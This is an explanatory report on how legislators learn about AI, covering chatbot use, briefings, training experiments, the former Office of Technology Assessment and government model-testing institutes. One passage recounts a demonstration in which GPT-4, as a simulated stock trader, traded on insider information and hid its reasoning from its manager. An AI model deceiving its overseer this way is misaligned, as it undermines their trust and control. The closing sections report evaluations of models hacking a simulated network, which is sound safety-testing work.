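Lawmakers who use AI reply that working without it is often worse. Priestley says that legislators in Vermont, as in many other states, have no offices or paid staff. While researching with AI, she came across a California law on personal data held by the state, contacted a campaign group about it, and introduced a bill based on it. She also has another person check what she develops with AI.

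The Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February. If members worked ten hours each day, they had less than 11 minutes per bill, including debate and voting. A member who can't read a bill in that time may be better off with an AI summary than with no summary.

Whether a chatbot's summary of a bill helps a lawmaker depends on what she would do without it. If she would have abstained or asked a colleague who knew the bill, a wrong summary could leave her worse off, because she would vote with more confidence than she should. Representative Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, who reads testimony herself, blames the legislature's leaders for running the session at a "dangerous breakneck speed". If Sawyer Clayton is right, chatbots may let the leaders keep up a pace they ought to slow.

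Users also say that seeing AI's mistakes makes people careful. Representative Nick Hoheisel of Kansas started experimenting with ChatGPT in 2023 and found that chatbots invented information, especially about case law. He now urges colleagues to "double and triple check their work". He has also supported several proposals to regulate AI, so using it hasn't turned him against regulation.

Representative Julie Johnson of Texas drew a similar lesson from the Research Service's trial, saying that policymakers "can't have a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. The service's staff saw the errors first-hand, but Johnson learned the lesson from Donfried's testimony and could have done so without ever using a chatbot. Her response supports testing AI and telling lawmakers the results at least as strongly as it supports having lawmakers use it.

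Users also learn caution from a system's errors only when they notice them. Hoheisel could look up a court case and find that it didn't exist, but a legislator who reads a summary instead of the bill can't tell that a "not" is missing. She would learn more by asking for a summary of a bill she wrote herself, since she'd recognise the mistakes and wouldn't be relying on the answer.

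## Do briefings, courses and demonstrations improve decisions?

Representative Johnson learned to be careful with AI summaries by listening to a witness, which took her less time than testing the tools herself. Experiments on real officials show that a short briefing can change what they do, at least when the policy is cheap and the parties don't fight over it. Hardly anyone has measured whether briefings on frontier AI lead to better decisions, so their effect is much less clear.

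### Who briefs Congress

In autumn 2023, four senators from both parties, led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine meetings called AI Insight Forums and chose the guests. More than 60 senators attended the first forum, where the guests included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, as well as union leaders, civil rights campaigners and researchers. The organisers kept reporters out, and senators couldn't question the guests aloud. When Schumer asked who thought the government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand.

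It is easy to agree on something that general. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year for AI research and development but left most of the rules to Congress's committees, which have yet to agree on any for frontier models. Nobody tested what the senators learned at the forums, so we can't tell whether they learned very little or learned a lot and then disagreed about what to do.

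Members had more chance to speak in April 2026, when a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and people who use AI at large companies. AP reported that Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri opened by praising the industry and later asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. Several members were worried about Mythos, which Anthropic had recently announced. Representative Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

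Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members he didn't think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research. In September 2026, lawmakers heard from Geoffrey Hinton in a closed session. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and has publicly put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. If he had been on the April panel, Crane would have heard a very different answer.

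A member of Congress will find it easier to admit not knowing what a model is in a closed session. Anna Eshoo, who helped lead the AI Caucus, a group of House members interested in AI, called it a "safe place" to ask questions, according to TRT World. But the public can't check what experts say in closed sessions, which matters more when some of the experts work for companies that Congress may regulate.

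### Courses for staff

Stanford University held its first congressional boot camp on AI in August 2022. *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022), an account by the university's AI institute, HAI, describes three days on campus for 25 congressional staff from both parties and both chambers. Most of the speakers it names worked at Stanford. One of them, John Hennessy, the university's former president, also chaired Google's parent company, so even a university course may not be entirely independent of the industry.

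ChatGPT came out three months after the course. Some of what the staff heard still holds, such as the computer scientist Percy Liang's point that competition was making AI companies more secretive. Other lessons need checking. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told them about a study of the tasks in hundreds of jobs, which found no job in which machine learning could do every task. The study assessed the systems of the time, so an aide who still relied on it in 2026 would be using evidence from before ChatGPT. Stanford repeats the course every year, but that helps only the people who attend.

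The Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond's think tank, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration. Transformer reports that the foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. These companies are the same interested parties that policymakers hear from in company briefings.

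The POPVOX Foundation trains congressional offices one at a time. Its managing director, Aubrey Wilson, says in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026) that staff at large briefings were often uncomfortable asking their real questions. So she meets with a whole office, goes through the rules, explains what a language model is, and types prompts into several approved models to show how their answers differ. Many staff had never written a prompt. Chiefs of staff invite her in, so offices that have banned AI, which arguably need the session most, are probably the least likely to get it.

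These sessions mainly teach people to use AI for office work. One of the most common early uses was thinking up acronyms for bills. People can become skilled at office tasks like this without learning anything about auditing a frontier model.

A recent experiment suggests that training at least needs to be specific to the tool. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training on that assistant, the assistant with general training on technology and law, or the general training alone. Judges with the specific training were more likely to adopt the assistant, but this does not show that they assessed it well.

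The public evidence on all three American programmes consists of who attended, what they heard and what the organisers thought of the programmes. None seems to have published a test of what participants knew before and after, or a comparison with staff who didn't attend.

### Two members who studied AI

A few members of Congress have studied AI in much more depth than a boot camp allows. TRT World reported that Don Beyer, then 73, was taking classes at George Mason University around his work in Congress for a master's degree in machine learning. He said learning to code also helped him think step by step about how to run an office or put together legislation. Before entering politics, Jay Obernolte studied engineering at the California Institute of Technology, earned a master's degree in AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, and started a video game company.

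An American master's degree usually takes 30 credits. The federal government defines a credit as about three hours of work a week for 15 weeks, so the degree takes roughly 1,350 hours, or 34 forty-hour weeks. Few members of Congress could spare that much time, and they would mostly learn how models work rather than what this year's models can do. Obernolte took his degree in the 1990s, long before today's language models.

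It's unclear whether Obernolte's training explains the detail in the draft law he wrote with Trahan, because someone interested enough to study AI might have written a detailed bill anyway. We also can't generalize from two members who chose to study AI.

Congress may not need 535 experts, though. TRT World describes Obernolte as one of the people his colleagues go to with questions about AI. Two field experiments in a state legislature, described in Zelizer's *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019), provide good evidence that legislators follow one another. If Beyer's degree improves his advice, colleagues who never study the subject could benefit from it. They would still have to choose the right colleague to ask, and a member who asks only her own party's expert may get a one-sided answer.

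### Getting a legislator's attention

The first obstacle to any briefing is that legislators may ignore the invitation. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Each office randomly received a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to further material and who signed up for and attended a webinar.

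Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the background email, and stories raised it by 34%, but the difference is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this held regardless of party. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more to both stories and expertise. This is encouraging because those offices probably had more to learn.

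These are relative increases. If 3 offices in 100 had responded to the plain email, 4 in 100 would have responded to the story. A click doesn't show that anyone understood the material or that it changed a vote, and an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator. The experiment took place in late 2021, according to The Living Library. Emails about AI were more novel then than they are now, when legislators have over a thousand AI bills to deal with.

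Legislators don't always want information, even when it is free. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports another field experiment, in which most state legislators showed little interest in learning what their constituents thought.

### When briefings change what officials do

Briefing legislators in person can influence which bills they support. For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed members on bills chosen at random. He met about 75 legislators, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. The briefings made members more likely to support a bill, especially one that already suited their ideology. Zelizer's explanation is that information reduces uncertainty, so a member who leans towards a bill becomes willing to put her name to it.

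Who gives the briefing also matters. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. A non-partisan member of the legislature's staff influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyists did.

The best evidence that a briefing can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors attending a convention in the capital. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained the letters' content and the results of randomized trials on them, and the mayors took away a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipalities were sending such letters.

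About 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group were using the policy presented at the session. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised it by about four points (0.379 × 10). The 10-point effect is for mayors who were willing to attend, who tended to be younger and were more often college graduates. It might not apply to those who preferred to spend the time networking.

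This is a large effect for 45 minutes, and the mayors' tax officials also came to think better of the letters. But Hjort and colleagues can't be sure that the research findings caused the change. Some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

In a second experiment, the same researchers gave 764 municipal officials lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and let them exchange some for the results of a study about early childhood programmes. On average, officials gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more for larger studies and changed their beliefs more in response to them, though probably by less than a statistician would recommend. About a quarter didn't change their beliefs at all.

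Reminder letters are an almost ideal subject for a briefing because they are cheap, a mayor can order them without asking anyone, and several trials had shown that they work. A senator briefed on third-party audits of frontier models needs 59 colleagues to agree with her, the audits are expensive, and no one has run a trial of them. An honest presenter would have to tell her so, which may be less persuasive than a printed summary of six successful studies.

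### Teaching officials to weigh evidence

If the evidence on AI remains weak and confusing, it may be better to teach officials how to judge evidence than to summarise it for them. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with this kind of teaching at an elite academy in Pakistan. The trainees were civil servants entering the service that year, though the paper calls them deputy ministers. A lottery assigned each trainee either *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to working out cause and effect from data, or a self-help book. They then watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two graded essays and discussed the book in a workshop. Classes had moved online because of the pandemic, which made the experiment easier to run, according to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*

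Four to six months later, those who had studied cause and effect scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's own assessments in research methods and policy. They were also willing to spend four times as much public money on randomized trials and half as much on data that showed only a correlation.

The researchers then asked everyone to choose between giving children deworming treatment and building school computer labs. After the trained group read a summary of a randomized trial that found long-term benefits from deworming, the share of them who chose it rose from 40% to 80%. The people who switched were those who had expected smaller benefits than the trial found, which suggests they were responding to the evidence and not just trying to please the researchers. In the self-help group, the summary had no such effect, and some people's beliefs moved in the wrong direction.

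This study comes closer to measuring judgement than anything else in the field, but it tested people on the same kind of evidence the course had taught them to trust, a randomized trial. Evidence on frontier AI is quite different, and includes forecasts, benchmark scores that depend on the software used to run the test, and incident reports that companies write themselves. A good course would have to teach officials to ask how a tester got a result, and nobody knows whether they would apply that skill in committee.

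In what seems to be the only published trial of an AI course for officials, the same team randomly assigned senior Pakistani bureaucrats to AI workshops (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024, *AI Education as State Capacity*). The workshops made them more willing to adopt AI and led them to allocate more money to digitisation. The researchers also randomly exposed some officials to campaigning about AI and fairness, which reduced both. Citizens on an online platform rated the efforts of AI-trained officials more highly, particularly in land disputes, and gave lower ratings after the fairness campaigning.

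In October 2021 the three researchers had registered *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), a plan that may be for the same project. They planned to divide 300 officials equally between a workshop on AI's benefits for policy, a workshop on its dangers, and no training. They would then measure how useful officials said AI was and what policies the officials chose.

So an AI course can shift officials' views in either direction, depending on what it covers. That makes the choice of speakers at a boot camp or forum more important, since a course taught mostly by enthusiasts would probably make officials more enthusiastic. The trial doesn't show which group of officials ended up with more accurate beliefs about AI, or whether the extra money for digitisation was well spent.

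### Facts that politicians don't want to hear

A briefing can also fail because politicians misread evidence that contradicts their views. In 2014, researchers in Denmark sent 954 city councillors tables about public services and asked which of two providers did better. One table gave the number of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools. The councillors had to work out the satisfaction rates, because a school with more satisfied parents can still have a lower rate. For example, 300 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied parents give a rate of 75%, while 210 and 40 give 84%.

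About three-quarters of councillors, whatever their politics, answered correctly when the tables called the providers A and B. Other councillors saw similar numbers labelled "public" and "private", and Danish parties have long argued about which sector should run local services. In this group, an estimated 84% to 98% of councillors whose views the numbers supported most strongly answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the numbers contradicted most strongly.

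When councillors saw five sets of figures instead of one, all pointing to the same answer, those who liked that answer got better at finding it, while those who disliked it hardly improved. In one version of the test, the gap between the two groups' success rates grew from 28 to 50 percentage points.

Politicians seem to judge evidence less well when they have to explain themselves. In a related experiment, the researchers told some people that they would have to justify their answers. This made members of the public rely less on their existing attitudes, but councillors relied on them more. Politicians get a lot of practice at defending a position, so a request for reasons may prompt them to do that instead of checking the numbers. The result somewhat supports the case for Eshoo's safe place, though a private briefing isn't the same as an anonymous survey.

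The Brazilian officials, by contrast, showed little sign of twisting evidence to fit their beliefs. The most likely reason is that early childhood programmes didn't divide them as private schools divide Danes. If so, the best time to brief legislators about AI is before their parties have taken sides. That time has passed for some questions, such as whether federal law should override the states' rules. Evidence may still get a fair hearing on questions that few voters feel strongly about, such as whether a computing threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

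The tables in the Danish study were fictitious and most of the councillors were part-time, so members of Congress might take real evidence more seriously, though they also have more to lose by changing their minds in public.

### Demonstrations of dangerous abilities

Some organisers show policymakers a danger instead of describing it. CivAI, a non-profit, has shown officials how AI can use a person's public profile to write a fraudulent email aimed at them. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, presented a simulation in which GPT-4 worked as a stock trader. The model received an inside tip about a merger, traded on it although it had been told that insider trading was wrong, and then hid the reason from its manager.

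Many groups that stage demonstrations depend on grants from donors who worry about AI. This gives them a reason to pick frightening examples, just as companies have a reason to pick flattering ones.

Critics object that a vivid example is memorable but doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2% of attempts. A team that tries 100 times has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of recording it at least once. A senator who sees only that recording can't tell whether the model does this in 2% of attempts or 90%, or how much the team helped it.

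Vivid claims about AI have misled at least one senator. In March 2023 Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" although nobody had programmed it to. AI researchers quickly pointed out that its developers had trained it on large amounts of text, including text about chemistry. Murphy was right that no programmer had written the chemistry in, but he made it sound as if the model had chosen to learn it.

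Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, said at the time that his team had to look for situations in which GPT-4 behaved like a crooked trader, and that models wouldn't act this way in most situations. His point was that it could happen at all, which showed how hard it is to make a model reliably honest. One real example refutes the claim that a model can't deceive its user. And if millions of people use a model, even a 2% failure rate means a lot of failures.

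That is a good reply as long as the audience hears all of it. A legislator deciding how much a safeguard should cost needs to know how often the result occurs as well as that it is possible, and organisers can tell her how many attempts failed and what the testers did to help. Letting her choose the input is better still. If CivAI's software writes a convincing fraudulent email to an aide she picks on the spot, she knows that the organisers didn't select a rare success in advance.

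Organisers could also easily test whether a demonstration informs people or just scares them. Before and after it, they could ask each person how many times in 100 attempts the model would do what the demonstration shows, and compare the answers with the real figure. If the average guess rose from 1 to 60 when the real figure was 2, the demonstration would have made the audience less accurate, even if many of them found it eye-opening.

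## What do permanent technical staff give a legislature?

Permanent technical staff can answer questions that come up after outside presenters have left. For example, a senator who watched a demonstration in March may want to know in May whether an amendment would have prevented what she saw. The US Congress once had an agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

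### From request to report

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, after years of complaints that members had to get technical advice from people with a stake in the answer. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. He meant scientists promoting government programmes, but lawmakers who get their briefings from AI companies have much the same problem.

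A study usually began with a letter from the chair of a congressional committee, who could also forward a request from the committee's senior minority member. The office's board could start one too. The board had 12 voting members, three from each party in each chamber, so any majority needed at least one vote from each party. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, a power that would be useful with companies that decide for themselves what to disclose.

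Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment ran its studies, hired contractors where they lacked expertise, and consulted an advisory panel of specialists and interested parties. Banta and Behney (2009), who both helped to run the office's health programme, describe this process in *Office of Technology Assessment health program*. The staff had the final say over the text, and Banta and Behney think this improved the reports, because the staff knew Congress. The reports laid out policy options and their likely effects, and left the choice to the members.

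The office produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. For the office's last decade, Congress capped its staff at 143, not counting contractors. Its 1995 budget was about $22 million before a late cut of $0.7 million.

### A vaccine and a lie detector

In the 1970s Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for elderly people, didn't pay for vaccines. In April 1978 the Office of Technology Assessment started a small study of the vaccine against pneumococcal pneumonia as part of its fellowship programme. Reviewers encouraged it to look at vaccine policy more broadly, and 17 months later it published *A Review of Selected Federal Vaccine and Immunization Policies* (1979).

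The analysis found the vaccine quite cost-effective. Merck Sharp & Dohme, which made one version of it, put the report in a special cover and took it to every office in Congress. No company would have done that for a report that found the vaccine poor value. In December 1980 Congress passed a law adding the vaccine to Medicare, and coverage began the following July. It was the first preventive treatment Medicare had paid for. Congress referred to the report in its deliberations, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Update of Federal Activities Regarding the Use of Pneumococcal Vaccine* (1984), but nobody can say whether the analysis or the lobbying mattered more.

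At least one observer protested that Congress had covered the less important vaccine and left out the one for influenza. The office agreed and analysed the influenza vaccine too, and Congress eventually covered it. Banta and Behney say Medicare also came to cover other preventive services that the office found cost-effective, but not cholesterol screening, which the office did not find cost-effective. The additions are better evidence of the office's influence than the omission, because Medicare already excluded preventive care by default.

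The two men are describing their own work, but they admit to failures. While working on an influential report on whether medical technologies are safe and effective, they and their advisory panel became so absorbed in the subject that they almost forgot to discuss how policymakers could use the information. A 1990 report proposing a better way to decide what Medicare covers seemed to have little effect.

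The office also later rechecked its vaccine analysis. By 1984, newer data suggested that pneumococcal pneumonia struck about 1.4 people per 1,000 each year, compared with the original estimate of 2.2, and that protection might not last as long in elderly people. The estimate that the vaccine prevented 80% of the cases it was designed for still looked reasonable. Congress got this correction because the original analysts, or their colleagues, still worked at the office.

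A second case shows how technical staff can assess a claim about accuracy. In February 1983 a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment about lie detectors, which the Reagan administration wanted to use more widely on officials with access to secrets. Nine months later the office published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), which found some evidence that the tests worked in criminal investigations, but very little that they worked for screening staff.

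The Office of Technology Assessment gave an example that any member could follow. Suppose one official in 1,000 is leaking secrets and a test for leakers is 99% accurate. Testing all 1,000 will probably catch the leaker, but it will also flag about ten innocent people (1% of the other 999), so about ten of the eleven people flagged will be innocent. A legislator could apply the same reasoning today to software meant to detect AI-written essays or dangerous chatbot users.

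### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and closing a congressional office let them start with Congress. Critics had complained about this office for years.

One complaint about the office was that it was slow. Reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said they too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Defenders replied that the staff also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice while a study was under way. In the office's early years, some critics had instead said it produced too many short analyses.

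The main argument against the office in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee that set its budget, acknowledged that the office had done a good job but said that other agencies could do the same work. He named the Congressional Research Service and Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the Research Service was busy with members' requests. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time, notes that critics had raised very similar concerns about duplication before the office existed.

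Inouye was mostly right. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, less than one a year. The old office's health programme alone had produced about 80 full assessments in 21 years, or nearly four a year. GAO may have been capable of more, but Congress gave it little money for assessments for most of that time.

The charge of bias is harder to judge. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The office's director asked three analysts to review the office's study, and they commended it, but Heritage considered the analysts unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, later said the staff had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. Heritage also praised the office's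 independence in its paper and found its quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies.

Even if every study was fair, Republicans had some reason to feel that the office worked for the other side. Committee chairs requested many of the studies, and Democrats chaired every House committee from the day the office opened until its final year. The balanced board could stop a slanted report, but it couldn't make the majority request studies on the questions the minority cared about.

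A proposal to move a smaller version of the office into the Research Service, with $15 million of its $22 million budget, failed. But Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office at any time by funding it.

### Who does the work now

GAO set up a science and technology team of 49 people in 2019. The team had 129 people by July 2022 (GAO, 2022), and GAO later projected 175 for 2025, including 41 with doctorates. There seems to be no published figure for 2026, and the team may have stopped growing, because GAO as a whole is shrinking. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, GAO planned for 3,210 staff, about 10% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

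The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reported that proposed cuts put about 2,200 GAO jobs at risk and could have ended its technology assessments. Congress didn't cut that deeply, but the episode shows how exposed the team is, since it has no law of its own and depends on instructions that Congress attaches to its annual spending bills.

The team is larger than the old office's permanent staff, but it also audits federal science programmes and writes guides to estimating the cost of big projects. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) lists 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers since the team began, and more than 90 technical consultations with Congress in 2024. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but doesn't fully replace what Congress lost.

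The Congressional Research Service, whose own trial of AI was disappointing, gives Congress quick answers. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on how to run themselves, recommended that the service do more of this work in science and technology. The academy also found that the number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and by more on some committees that handle science. The loss of these staff may matter as much as the loss of the Office of Technology Assessment, because somebody on the committee has to understand the options in an assessment well enough to turn one into a bill.

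It is hard to show that expert staff change what a legislature produces. Political scientists have scored members of the US House on how many bills they sponsor and how far those bills get, and compared the scores with payroll records. Members with more experienced legislative staff tend to score higher. But effective members may attract better staff, experience in Congress isn't the same as technical knowledge, and a high score doesn't mean the laws were good. The field experiments in state legislatures give stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that a non-partisan staff member influenced legislators more than lobbyists did.

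So much else changed in Congress in 1995 that nobody could separate the effect of closing the Office of Technology Assessment from the effects of the other changes.

### Borrowed experts

Some congressional offices get technical staff from outside programmes. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The programme pays the fellow, which makes the arrangement very attractive for a member with a fixed budget.

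Critics object that many such programmes have links to the technology industry. Horizon drew particular attention in 2023 because much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy had also once given money to OpenAI. Some critics feared that fellows would favour the leading AI companies, and others feared that they would push Congress to worry about distant catastrophes. Horizon answered that it had no policy agenda, that it didn't select fellows for their views on long-term risk, and that its fellows disagreed with one another.

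That answer covers who gets in, but not where fellows go next. Someone on a one-year placement who hopes to work for an AI company, or for a group that the same donors support, has a reason not to annoy them. Permanent staff can leave for industry too, but they don't have to start looking for a job within months of arriving.

Kosar thinks these fellowships do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. He also asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself. Pay is part of the reason, but Congress doesn't need the world's best AI researchers to explain a benchmark score to a committee. He thinks it could recruit people who know far more than the average legislator, and that the bigger obstacle is political, because voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

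The vaccine study suggests that fellows are most useful when they work alongside permanent staff. The study began as a fellowship project, but the office broadened and published it, then corrected it five years later. If a fellow writes a memo on AI audits for one senator and leaves in December, nobody may notice when the memo goes out of date.

Six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to Moran (2026) in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. That is about 360 lobbyists, two and a half times the permanent staff of the old office.

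### Germany and Britain

Germany has had an equivalent office since 1990. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs it under contract to the national parliament, the Bundestag, so its researchers have a university career to return to. Transformer reports that Germany was one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT came out. A permanent office can start work as soon as members ask because it doesn't have to recruit first, but OpenAI still released GPT-4 within those six months.

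Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is best known for four-page briefings. Its advisers and visiting doctoral students interview experts, write up the evidence and send drafts to outside reviewers. Even short briefings can be slow to appear. The office's main briefing on AI policy came out in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

Members of both parliaments mainly need help questioning ministers' proposals, whereas members of Congress also have to write proposals. No study seems to have measured whether either office's work on AI changed a law or improved members' knowledge.

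### Proposals to rebuild

On 29 October 2026, five days before the elections, four House Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to revive the old office as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* sets out how it would answer the complaints of the 1990s:

- Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and get a reply within 14 days.
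- The board would try to balance full assessments between requests from each party, and publish an annual count.
- The office would coordinate with GAO and the Research Service to avoid duplicating their work.
- It could bring in outside scientists and engineers for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest.

The annual count is a sensible response to the old imbalance in who asked the office questions, but it wouldn't protect the office from a party that disliked its findings.

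The bill has no budget. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* gives $6 million as the most recent request for restarting the office, while Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year. The old budget was worth about $45 million in today's money, or roughly $315,000 for each of the 143 permanent posts once contractors and other costs are included. At that rate, $6 million would pay for 19 posts. If each of the 535 voting members sent two questions a year, each of the 19 staff would have to answer more than one a week on top of the long assessments. GAO's team gave about 90 consultations in 2024, so demand might be lower, but if the office proved popular it would soon miss its own deadline.

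The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to advise it, published two cheaper proposals in July 2026 as draft bills for which it was seeking sponsors. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would give GAO's team its own legal basis for ten years, with $13.4 million a year and a fellowship programme. That is less than $77,000 for each of the team's 175 members, so GAO would presumably have to keep paying much of the cost from its general budget. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science adviser to direct members' questions to the right experts, hold monthly off-the-record briefings and keep a database of available fellows. The National Academy of Public Administration had recommended a similar adviser in 2019, partly to help committees hire technical staff.

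The House bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then, and similar bills have failed since 2019. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for the office, but the final spending law, which the Republican-led Senate also had to accept, did not include the money. With Democrats about to control both chambers, supporters have a better chance of getting the money than they have had in some time.

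### Two weeks or eighteen months

Even a well-funded office would have to decide which questions about AI deserve a long study. The table shows how long several kinds of work take and how much METR's time horizon for AI agents would grow in that time.

| Type of work | Time needed | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine report, 1979 | 17 months | 5.4-fold | 19-fold |
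| Lie detector report, 1983 | 9 months | 2.4-fold | 4.8-fold |
| German study of generative AI, 2023 | About 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Reply under the 2026 House bill | 14 days | 5% | 8% |

A 17-month study of what the best AI agents can do would describe systems that companies had stopped selling by the time a committee read it. A short memo marked with its date is much better, because staff can replace it when the next model comes out. GAO's two-page explainers and consultations already come close to this, though an explainer helps only if someone keeps it up to date.

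Many of the questions in an AI bill change much more slowly. A committee might ask whether companies report accidents honestly when the law lets them define an accident, or what happened when other industries paid their own auditors. The evidence comes from aviation, banking and medicine, so better chatbots won't change it. Those questions deserve a year of work and careful outside review, especially if the resulting law will last for decades. Congress could still get preliminary findings in briefings, as it did from the old office.

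In two weeks, an analyst can read the published evidence on a model and explain why two test scores differ, but she can't run many new tests or get several experts to review her answer. The 1972 Act also bars the office from operating its own laboratories or test facilities. Unless Congress changes that, its staff could tell a senator which tests a company should have run on its model, but somebody else would have to run them.

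## What do government testing institutes add?

Several governments now have a body that can test frontier models or order others to test them. Britain has the AI Security Institute, the EU has its AI Office, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. These bodies can learn things about a model that a legislator could not learn by using a chatbot, but governments don't always listen to them.

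### From an agreement to a report

Testing usually starts when a company agrees to hand over a model. In May 2026 the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, says in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers don't get the refusals that ordinary users do.

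The testers then choose a task that resembles the harm they are worried about. They give the model tools and a large enough budget to show what it can do, run the task several times in case one success was luck, and score each attempt. The developer gets the details so it can fix weaknesses, officials get a briefing, and the public sometimes gets a summary.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

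Each puzzle tests only a few skills, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. It could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word on average.)

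Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The improvement from three successes to six could also be luck. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them, the newer one would lead by at least three about one time in five. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed to complete it, so a real improvement is more likely.

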